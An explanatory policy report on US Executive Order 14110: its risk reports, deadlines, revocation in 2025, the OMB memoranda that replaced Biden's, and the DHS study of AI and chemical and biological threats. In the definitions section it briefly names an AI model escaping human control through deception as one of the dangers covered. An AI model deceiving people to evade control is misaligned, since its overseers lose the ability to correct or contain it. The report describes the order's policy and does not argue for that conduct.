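# Risk reports ordered by US Executive Order 14110 and what became of them after its revocation

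## The 2023 order and the reports it required

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It must rest on authority the president already has under the Constitution or existing law, and a later president can revoke it. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing agencies to study the risks of artificial intelligence, and in many cases to act on them, by fixed deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after agencies had finished most of the reports.

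The order's full text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Biden opened with the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and threats to national security. He then set eight goals: safe and secure AI, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, competent government use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

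Most of the rest of the order assigns tasks to named officials, each with a deadline in days. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 separate requirements. The order gave private companies few direct duties, mainly requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Its wording also reflects the limits of a president's authority. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fall outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden "encouraged" them to take part, whereas he directed the Cabinet departments. Some tasks applied only as far as the law and available funding allowed.

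### Terms in the order

Section 3 contains 33 definitions, of which a handful matter for the reports.

A *dual-use foundation model* is, roughly, a large general model that could help somebody do serious harm. To meet the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means it learns from raw material without people labelling the examples (by predicting the next word of a text, for instance). It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and be useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

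The order lists three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; powerful hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and escaping human control by deception. A model still counts if its developer supplies it with safeguards against these uses, so the test is what the model could do if someone got around those safeguards.

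The definition set a numerical threshold only for size. It excluded a model with five billion parameters, however dangerous the model might be. Phrases such as "high levels of performance" and "easily modified" had no threshold, which left a good deal to the judgement of whoever applied the definition.

A *model weight* is a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Section 4.6 of the order covers dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights, such as those posted on the internet, but does not use the term "open-weight model". The drafters saw substantial benefits to innovation in such releases, but also a substantial danger, because people who have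 a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

*Red-teaming* is structured testing in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. The term is broader here than in computer security, because testers look for discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse the system as well as security holes. *Synthetic content* means images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered.

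### Nine reporting tasks

The main risk reports came from nine tasks in sections 4, 6 and 7.

| Section | Responsible | Deadline | Recipient | Question | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3(a)(i) | Agencies that regulate or oversee critical infrastructure | 90 days (28 January 2024), then at least yearly | Secretary of Homeland Security | How could AI make infrastructure more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and what would reduce the danger? | First round by 29 January 2024, according to the White House |
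| 4.3(a)(ii) | Treasury | 150 days (28 March 2024) | The public | How should financial institutions manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI? | 27 March 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | 180 days (27 April 2024) | The president | Could AI help someone develop or produce CBRN weapons, which types of model might do so, and how should the government oversee them? | Announced 29 April 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense Department, by contract with the National Academies | 120 days (27 February 2024) for the contract; none for the study | Secretary of Defense and four other officials | How can AI raise or lower biosecurity risks, and what are the dangers of training models on the government's biological data? | Contract by 28 March 2024; study in March 2025 |
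| 4.5(a) | Commerce Department | 240 days (26 June 2024) | White House budget director and national security adviser | What methods exist to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, and to stop AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without consent? | By 25 June 2024 |
| 4.6 | Commerce Department, through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | 270 days (26 July 2024) | The president | What are the benefits and risks of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and what should policy be? | Published 30 July 2024 |
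| 6(a)(i) | Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days (27 April 2024) | The president | What are the effects of AI on the labor market? | 21 March 2024 |
| 6(a)(ii) | Labor Department | 180 days (27 April 2024) | The president | How well could agencies support workers who lose their jobs to AI? | By 29 April 2024, according to the White House |
| 7.1(b) | Attorney General | 365 days (29 October 2024) | The president | Where does the criminal justice system use AI, from sentencing to forensics, and what limits and practices should apply? | By 30 October 2024 |

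Some of these dates are more certain than others. Treasury's and the economic advisers' reports carry their own publication dates, which Stanford HAI recorded in a line-by-line tracker of the order. The date for the synthetic-content report comes from a White House spokesperson, in Axios' *White House hits latest AI EO deadlines* (2024). Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024), published the day after the deadline, describes the criminal justice report as already submitted.

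The order did not require six of the nine reports to be published. Five of these were reports to the president, and the sixth, on synthetic content, went to two of his senior officials. The omission looks deliberate, because Biden told a council of outside science advisers both to submit its report on AI in research and to make it public. Agencies still released some of the six. The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, put its findings into a chapter of the annual *Economic Report of the President*. Homeland Security released selected findings from its report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in a fact sheet. By the end of May 2024, Stanford HAI had found no evidence that the Labor Department had completed its report on displaced workers, other than the White House's statement that it had.

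Of the nine, only Treasury's had to be a public report from the start. That suited its intended readers, banks and other financial firms looking for good practice.

Each agency responsible for a sector, such as energy or transport, had to send Homeland Security an infrastructure assessment within 90 days and a new one at least every year. According to the White House, nine agencies submitted the first round. Homeland Security did not release the details, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) argued that it had a reasonable case for withholding them. Full disclosure could endanger national security, and even a list of the agencies that had missed the deadline might reveal which ones were unprepared. The Energy Department published a summary of its own assessment in April 2024.

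Biden's order assigned the biosecurity study to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, an independent body outside the executive branch that advises the government. The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract with the Academies but set no deadline for the study. In April 2024 the Academies were still choosing a committee, whose first closed meeting was due on 14 June. The study came out nine months after that, and by then the order had been revoked.

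### Counting the days

Each deadline in the table runs from 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. Treasury had 150 days, until 28 March 2024, and published its report one day early, on 27 March.

The 180-day deadline fell on Saturday 27 April 2024. Homeland Security announced its CBRN report on Monday 29 April, and the White House declared every 180-day action complete and on schedule the same day in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024). The announcement doesn't show whether the president had received the report by Saturday, but it was at most two days late. The economic advisers, who had the same deadline, had published their report 37 days early.

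The open-weight report was due on day 270, Friday 26 July. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) again reported that all the required actions were complete. NTIA, the Commerce agency responsible, did not publish the report until Tuesday 30 July, but this is compatible with the White House's account because section 4.6 set a deadline only for submitting it to the president. Stanford HAI last updated the statuses in its tracker on 18 June, so the tracker cannot be used to establish when the president received the report.

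### How much the agencies completed

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had finished on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". Two outside bodies checked parts of that claim.

The Stanford researchers counted a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets, such as an agency's announcement or independent press coverage. They marked partial or ambiguous cases as in progress and the rest as not verifiably implemented. At 90 days, the White House said that 21 requirements were due and had been completed. The researchers could confirm 11 of them in full and found progress on eight more, but for the other two they found no evidence beyond the government's own claims. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements (71%)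 that were due and that the White House called complete, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

That percentage reflects only what outsiders could see, so it probably understates what agencies did. The tracker listed the infrastructure assessments as "in progress" largely because almost nobody outside government had seen one. It was lenient about content, though, and could mark a task as implemented because a document existed, even if the document was incomplete. For example, it marked the CBRN task as implemented based on the selected findings. Biden had also told the Labor Department to publish principles for employers that covered, at a minimum, the risk of job displacement. Stanford HAI counted a set of questions and answers on the department's website as meeting this requirement, while noting that it did not mention displacement.

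The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had better access. Its auditors read internal documents and interviewed officials from January to September 2024. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they selected 13 requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear product. All 13 were fully implemented, but they concerned management and hiring, such as setting up a White House AI Council or issuing guidance on pay for AI specialists. None was a risk report, so this result is no evidence about the nine tasks in the table.

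One of the 13 requirements GAO reviewed was a framework for deciding which new technologies should go first through the government's security approval for cloud services. It was due in January 2024, and the responsible agency finalized it on 27 June. GAO rated the framework fully implemented because it was assessing completion, not punctuality. The White House had announced in January that agencies had met all the 90-day deadlines, which can be true only if it counted something short of the finished framework. Its claims that work was on schedule therefore deserve some caution, at least for tasks that left no dated document.

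Other deadlines ran from the completion of an earlier task. Guidance on authenticating and detecting synthetic content was due 180 days after Commerce's report on the subject. The budget director would then have another 180 days to tell agencies how to label what they publish. Similarly, once Homeland Security had issued safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, the national security adviser and the budget director had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making them mandatory. Stanford HAI calculated that the infrastructure mandate would fall due on 22 December 2024, the content guidance on 23 December at the latest, and the labelling instructions as late as 21 June 2025, five months after Trump took office.

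## How the order was revoked and what that did to finished reports

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148. By his count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list, between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected to diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

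Trump gave his reasons for revoking the AI order three days later, in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. He described the revoked policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also set a new one-sentence policy of keeping and extending America's dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

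### The review of work done under the order

Both orders called for a review. In the first, Trump told the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 cancelled documents. He also gave them 45 days to suggest more Biden orders to cancel. On 14 March he revoked 18 more, none of them about AI.

The review in Executive Order 14179 dealt only with AI. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to "immediately" review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under the 2023 order, and to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. The head of each agency concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as was appropriate and lawful. If that could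 not be done immediately, the agency had to grant whatever exemptions its existing rules allowed in the meantime.

The threshold is low, since an action that only "may be" inconsistent with the policy meets it, and it is also vague. National security is one of the stated purposes of American dominance, so one official could defend a study of AI and biological weapons as serving the policy while another attacked its recommendations as a burden on developers. Accuracy is not part of the test, so a well-supported finding could still count as an obstacle.

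Trump did not require the three advisers to publish what they identified, and they do not appear to have done so. He also set no end date for the review. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it a 180-day review in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, but the order's 180-day limit is for writing an AI Action Plan. Without a published list, nobody outside government can say whether a particular report passed the test, so the evidence has to come from what agencies did afterwards.

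### Why the effect depends on legal form

What the revocation did to work that officials had already carried out under the order depends on what kind of work it was.

Revoking the order on 20 January 2025 had no legal effect on finished reports, because they were not legally binding. Treasury's advice to banks on cybersecurity, for example, imposed no legal duties before or after that date. An agency can disown a report or take it offline, but that doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

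Revoking the order ended the recurring duties it had created. The second round of yearly infrastructure assessments was due by 28 January 2025, eight days after the revocation. Agencies could still make new assessments under their other powers, but the order no longer required them to. The same was true of one-off tasks that were still outstanding. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that agencies had reported meeting their goals except for a few 2025 deadlines.

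Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department had proposed two rules but finalized neither before Biden left office. The first, from January 2024, would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who tried to train large models on American computers. The second, from September 2024, would have made developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety-test results. On 20 January Trump also froze rulemaking across the government pending review, which stopped both proposals, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the order's requirement that companies share their safety tests halted the same day.

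Guidance, meaning written instructions from one part of the government to others, stands until somebody replaces it.

Anything with a second legal basis can survive the order's revocation. Biden had used the 2023 order to amend a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to Congress and noted that the emergency remained in effect, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Commerce's AI Safety Institute, renamed in June 2025, also survived. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that Commerce had created it under powers it held long before Biden's order.

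### The two memoranda on agencies' own use of AI

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, are the best test of the rule about guidance. The first, M-24-10, is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, told every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and apply minimum safeguards to any use that affected people's rights or safety. The second, M-24-18, issued in October 2024, covered the purchase of AI systems.

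Trump singled out both memoranda in Executive Order 14179 and gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise them, which implies that they had survived the revocation of the 2023 order. M-24-10 stayed in force for 73 days after the revocation. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, replaced it on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline, with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

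Vought could not have withdrawn M-24-10 without replacing it. Young had based the memorandum on two Acts of Congress as well as the 2023 order, and an executive order cannot cancel a statute. Vought acknowledged in a footnote to the replacement that one of the Acts, the AI in Government Act of 2020, required OMB to issue such a document.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
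| Chief AI Officer | At every agency | At every agency |
| Minimum civil-service grade for that post in smaller agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Duty of that officer to promote equity and inclusion | Yes | No |
| Uses of AI that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact", one category covering both |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly |
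| Published compliance plans | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 |

The White House (2025) presented the new memoranda as a way to "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but the written requirements changed less than that suggests. Agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects in writing and shut it down if it cannot meet the minimum practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the old and new texts and concludes that the continuity is "more striking than the change". Brookings dates the new memoranda to 15 April, but M-25-21 bears the earlier date. The Brookings comparison also found that Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent, both of which were on Young's list.

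OMB treated the purchasing rules in much the same way. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which replaced M-24-18, keeps most of the earlier principles, according to Brookings. It adds a preference for American-made AI, and a vendor now needs an agency's express permission before using that agency's unpublished data to train models it sells commercially.

The memoranda drew this attention because agencies had to obey them. Even officials who disliked M-24-10 had to comply while it was in force. The risk reports were not binding, so the new administration could leave them in place and ignore them without legal consequences.

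### The argument over the repeal

Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* reported that his platform accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump, had complained the previous summer that America would "hamstring" itself with regulation while China pressed ahead. Another supporter in the industry, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, called the order too long but strongly agreed with some parts and declined to name anything harmful in it.

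The charge of ideology had some basis, since civil rights was one of Biden's eight goals and Young had made Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting equity. It is harder to see how the charge applies to a study of weapons risks or bank cybersecurity. The charge about innovation is weaker, at least as a description of what the order had already done, since its main direct duty on companies was to report their safety tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how those confidential exchanges had worked, so there was little evidence either way about how heavy the burden was. Trump's advisers later made a more careful complaint in the Action Plan, writing that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Commerce never finalized the rules that would have tested that prediction.

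Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the repeal had come too late to matter much. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she told the newspaper. Companies, states and federal agencies were already using the reports. She also argued that Biden had built on themes from Trump's first term. Vought's memorandum supports that argument, since it relies repeatedly on Executive Order 13960, Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government.

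Givens was right about the finished reports, but her claim is too broad for the rest of the order, because the company reporting, the yearly infrastructure assessments and the pending rules were still in progress.

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office who had helped shape Biden's approach, called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". This was accurate in January, when Trump had put nothing in the order's place. By the summer it was only partly accurate, because OMB had replaced the rules for the government's own use of AI and kept most of their substance. The Action Plan had no equivalent to the requirement that companies report safety tests.

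### How the early forecasts turned out

In the first week, Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the order's products into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. It expected the standalone projects to survive unless the new administration objected to something specific in them, and thought everything else was more exposed. This reasoning was close to the distinction by legal form above, and most of the group's forecasts were right. The AI Safety Institute was renamed, as it expected. It also thought the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power and data, would not close at once, and in July the Action Plan recommended building it up. The group was half right about OMB's guidance. It thought the terms "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" were at risk, and Vought dropped them, but he kept most of the safeguards attached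 to them.

The Action Plan recommends that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems. This finished document was therefore more open to revision than the forecast implied. NIST had published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order, so the plan's proposed revisions were not limited to documents produced under the order.

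The Council on Foreign Relations thought the administration could keep the Biden-era actions that helped American leadership and remove their burdensome parts, repeal everything important and start again, or repeal without replacing. OMB took the first approach in its memoranda. The administration repealed the company reporting duty without replacing it, at least up to the Action Plan. The Council had presented these as alternatives for the administration's policy as a whole, but in practice the choice varied by item.

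### Where the documents went

When a president leaves office, the National Archives preserves a copy of the old White House website. Biden's White House documents therefore moved to an archive site, including OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the public draft of M-24-10. The move is routine and does not reflect a judgement on their contents. Vought's memorandum cites the same archive for a government circular on managing information, which agencies must still follow.

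Departments run their own websites, and outdated documents can stay on them for a long time. The Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) was still on the agency's website in May 2026, more than a year after Vought had rescinded the memorandum. Finding a document on a government website is therefore poor evidence that anyone in government still endorses it.

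Neither example shows which of the nine risk reports are still where agencies first posted them. In January 2025, two days after the repeal, Givens described the order's reports as available to everyone, but no review could have had much effect by then. The revocation made little difference to public access to the infrastructure assessments or the Labor Department's report on displaced workers, because outsiders had seen almost nothing of either.

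### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came closest to replacing the 2023 order as a statement of national policy. Trump had ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179, which required it to be submitted to him by 22 July 2025, and the White House published it on 23 July. Before writing it, officials asked the public which policies would best serve American AI dominance and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

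Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. It has 23 numbered pages in three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each part consists of short policy statements followed by "recommended policy actions", most of which name a lead agency. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described the contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Unlike the tasks in Biden's order, a recommendation in the plan takes effect only if an agency acts on it under its existing powers, or if the president or Congress turns it into an order or a law.

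None of the plan's 30 footnotes cites a report written under the 2023 order, and the plan names the order only once, to note that Trump rescinded it. The missing citations are weaker evidence that the signatories disregarded those reports than they seem, because the footnotes cite very little research of any kind and almost no evidence on any risk. Twenty-four of them refer to statutes, executive orders and other presidential documents. The other six include the two new OMB memoranda, a speech by Vice President Vance and the NIST framework that the plan recommends changing.

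### Continued, restated, lapsed or reversed

This report uses four labels for what has happened to findings and recommendations since January 2025. A finding or recommendation has *continued* if officials still act on it under its own name, as they do with the Chief AI Officers. It is *restated* if the same point appears in later policy without credit to the earlier document. It has *lapsed* if nobody acts on it any more. The presumption that AI used in election infrastructure needs special safeguards lapsed when Vought left it off his list. A finding or recommendation is *reversed* if officials have replaced it with its opposite. For example, Young had told Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion, but in Executive Order 14148 Trump told agency heads to end diversity, equity and inclusion work he considered unlawful.

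The labels apply to single findings, because one report can contain findings that fared quite differently.

"Restated" is the easiest label to misuse. It means only that the same advice appears again. Similar wording alone does not prove that the later advice came from the earlier text, because both may have drawn on an older source. Young's and Vought's memoranda, for instance, both required public inventories of AI uses, but Trump had called for these inventories in 2020 and Congress had already required them by law.

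The Action Plan from Trump's advisers recommends expanding PermitAI, an Energy Department project that uses AI to speed up environmental reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed new Energy Department permitting tools among the products of Biden's order. The match in agency and purpose makes a connection likely, but proving that Biden had ordered PermitAI would take the department's own records, such as a citation of the order or a chain of dated documents linking the two.

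## The Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Biden asked for an assessment of how AI might help someone make CBRN weapons, and for recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" how developers train, deploy and publish the relevant models, including requirements for safety evaluations. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave the task to his department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. The office supplied detection equipment, training and expertise to other parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), such as the Secret Service and the customs agency, and to state and local police. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney, headed the office from 2023 to 2025.

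### Who took part

Callahan called the report "a big group effort" on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), a group that brings together officials and AI experts. Her staff talked to every major developer of large language models, and to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then circulated their findings repeatedly among federal agencies. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, Mayorkas gave a similar list in the report and added the Energy Department and outside firms that evaluate models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, then new, also took part.

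Callahan described interviews and consultation. She did not mention any experiments by her staff to measure how much a model helped someone, so the findings depended heavily on what the people they consulted knew and were willing to share. The AI companies also had a stake in the outcome, since the president had asked how to regulate or oversee them.

Although Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover asked Callahan which threat was most urgent. Callahan said AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, and that some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. The Energy Department, which has the government's main expertise on nuclear weapons, was also writing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.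 The CWMD Office's public findings therefore contain little about those two.

### Finished in April, published in June

When DHS announced the report in April 2024, the link in its news release led only to the fact sheet (DHS, 2024). Barr (2024) had only selected excerpts of the report for an ABC News story published the same day, *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*.

The full 24-page report came out about eight weeks later. MeriTalk dates the release to Friday 21 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), whose reporters saw the document before its release, dates it to Monday 24 June. Both could be right if DHS posted the report on the Friday and publicized it on the Monday, but this is unconfirmed.

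The order had not required publication, so the delay broke no deadline. The best available explanation for the report's release is a reference in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* to "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers". FedScoop does not name the advisers or give their reasons.

### The findings

The office warned mainly that AI could lower the barriers to chemical and biological attacks. It wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attackers better at planning and carrying them out. In Barr's April headline, AI technologies "make it easier", but Callahan told the Washington AI Network on 1 July that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. She was making a forecast, and she wanted safeguards in place before it came true, not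 five years later.

The forecast also applied more to some steps towards a weapon than to others. Callahan told Nover that physically creating these weapons "remains hard", and that many steps separate an idea from its execution. Her office wanted to place obstacles along that path, preferably near the beginning, an approach she called "pathway defeat". Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, similarly told Barr that he expected AI to be more useful for research and theoretical design than for manufacture, especially for nuclear weapons.

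The office warned that an attacker might get around the physical barrier by anonymously using a commercial laboratory that lets customers run experiments remotely, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* reported that the office also found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced fabricated information. The office expected further development to make the models more accurate, but some experts told Axios that certain errors might be very hard to remove.

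Four other findings explain why the office thought the country was badly prepared.

The first was that developers were handling the problem in very different ways. In 2023 the leading companies had given the White House voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers, including biological and chemical ones. Callahan found that they meant well but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". Some had hired chemists and biologists, others relied on their ordinary safety teams, and some asked the government to look at their work.

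They also had uneven access to expertise. A company cannot easily test for a danger that nobody on its staff is qualified to recognize, and the knowledge needed is "dual-use", meaning the same science may help make a medicine or a toxin. The office therefore wanted industry, government and academia to keep talking to each other.

The office wrote that existing biological and chemical security rules, and their enforcement, had "known limitations" that, combined with AI tools, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intentional or not. Callahan gave Nover an example of a missing rule, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required high-risk chemical sites to take security measures until Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. She said it would be "great" to have it back.

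No single law governed oversight of AI research and development. Responsibility was spread across many agencies, which made it harder to share information and regulate consistently. Callahan also saw an advantage in this, because officials could choose among export controls, reviews of foreign investment, privacy law and intellectual property law, depending on the case.

### The benefits

The order had also asked how AI could help counter these threats, and the office gave this a good deal of attention. AI could reveal an attack early by picking out patterns that people miss. DHS already used it to screen passengers and cargo. The office also called for tools to help trace a chemical or biological agent to its source and to check whether countries were complying with weapons agreements. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also mentions support for the National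 Biodefense Strategy and cooperation with other countries.

Callahan said her staff were already using AI to refine the algorithms in their detection equipment and to look for signs of a biological threat in published information. She told the Washington AI Network that she was less worried after working on the report than before it, partly because developers had cooperated with her and partly because the technology was still at an early stage.

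The office could judge AI's benefits for detection better than the risks from models because it bought and ran detection systems itself. It relied more on model developers and outside experts to judge the risks.

### What the office recommended

A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the CWMD Office would explore how to carry out the report's non-binding recommendations through existing federal coordination groups and White House-led work. Six of the recommendations would have changed how developers or scientists work.

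The office wanted the government to support "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. A developer could, for example, publish a model's code but give the weights only to researchers it had vetted. These practices matter most for models built for biology or chemistry, and for biological design tools, which generate new biological molecules. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. The office therefore also asked for better protection against theft or leaks of weights, such as training staff to spot insider threats.

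Callahan, however, told Nover that open release "wasn't the focus of the report" and that she cared more about what data had gone into a model than about whether its weights were open.

The office proposed that suppliers of high-risk tools and services verify their customers, much as banks must under "Know Your Customer" rules. A supplier would check a person's identity and credentials before giving them access to a specialized design tool. These checks work only if most suppliers adopt them, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. The office also suggested extra credentials for access to sensitive scientific databases, closer oversight of remotely operated laboratories, and a named official in each biological laboratory to monitor the point where a digital design becomes a physical product.

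Callahan told Nover that safe-harbor reporting had two parts. Laboratory staff and people selling supplies would report anything suspicious, and those who reported would be protected from civil or criminal prosecution, even if they had inadvertently created a new threat. Without that protection, a scientist who accidentally makes a dangerous discovery has a reason to keep quiet. Callahan acknowledged that the second part "may need regulation", since an agency cannot promise immunity on its own.

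**Protection of sensitive data.** The office called for criteria to decide which chemical and biological data to keep out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. FedScoop gives the example of genetic sequence information linked to how harmful an organism is. A model trained without such data should know less about the most dangerous subjects, however its user phrases a question. Callahan acknowledged that models had already been trained on much of the public material, so the measure would mostly affect later data. Researchers working on vaccines and treatments also need some of the same information, so the office wrote of "tactical" exclusion and of protecting data as an alternative to excluding it.

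The government would write standard questions for testing language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Evaluators would score a model's answers and compare the score with the threshold. FedScoop found it unclear what this would entail in practice. Some of this vagueness may be unavoidable, because publishing a detailed list of dangerous questions and answers would itself be dangerous. The office's solution was to train testers on specific threats if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. Callahan wanted the AI Safety Institute to turn the government's expertise into unclassified guidance that did not amount to a recipe.

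The office proposed a standard framework for third parties to evaluate and red-team models before release, building on the companies' 2023 commitments. Developers would continue to report hazards they found after release. Callahan said the office preferred to give companies benchmarks, guidelines and codes of conduct for their own tests. It did not want government staff to red-team private models.

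The remaining advice was for the government. Agencies would add AI to the plans that carry out the National Biodefense Strategy and three national security memoranda, agree on what information to classify, and include these risks in their regular intelligence sharing with states and cities. DHS's AI Safety and Security Board, a new advisory group of executives and officials, would help spread good practice.

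### Overseeing rather than regulating

The office's response to Biden's request offered much on oversight but almost nothing on regulation. Callahan told Nover that the office was not asking for new powers or rules "in the first instance". Mayorkas thought regulation was too slow for such a fast-changing technology.

She wanted officials to develop standards with the companies first, then use existing law against those who caused harm, and go to Congress only if gaps remained. She said a company that broke its voluntary commitments might face civil penalties, but she did not say under which law.

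She based her argument for standards on her work in the early 2000s with companies that had adopted voluntary rules on targeted online advertising to avoid legislation. The rules were vague, and each company applied them in its own way. She told the Washington AI Network that this led to a "race to the bottom" in which companies claimed to comply but did not really do so. She wanted AI developers to have specific, shared standards from the start.

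The comparison supports setting standards, but it also suggests that standards are not enough. Callahan noted that the advertising scheme had no real enforcement mechanism either. Clear standards make it easier to see when a company falls short, but somebody still has to act on it, and the office proposed no one to do so. There is a reasonable case for delay, though it does not answer the request for requirements. A defender of the office could argue that in mid-2024 nobody knew what a good test for these dangers looked like, and that a rule requiring a bad test would have been worse than none.

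### RAND's companion study

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, also studied the problem in *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. RAND publicly describes the study as a response to Biden's order. The researchers assessed how AI might create or worsen chemical and biological threats and how to prevent such misuse. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as the CWMD Office largely had.

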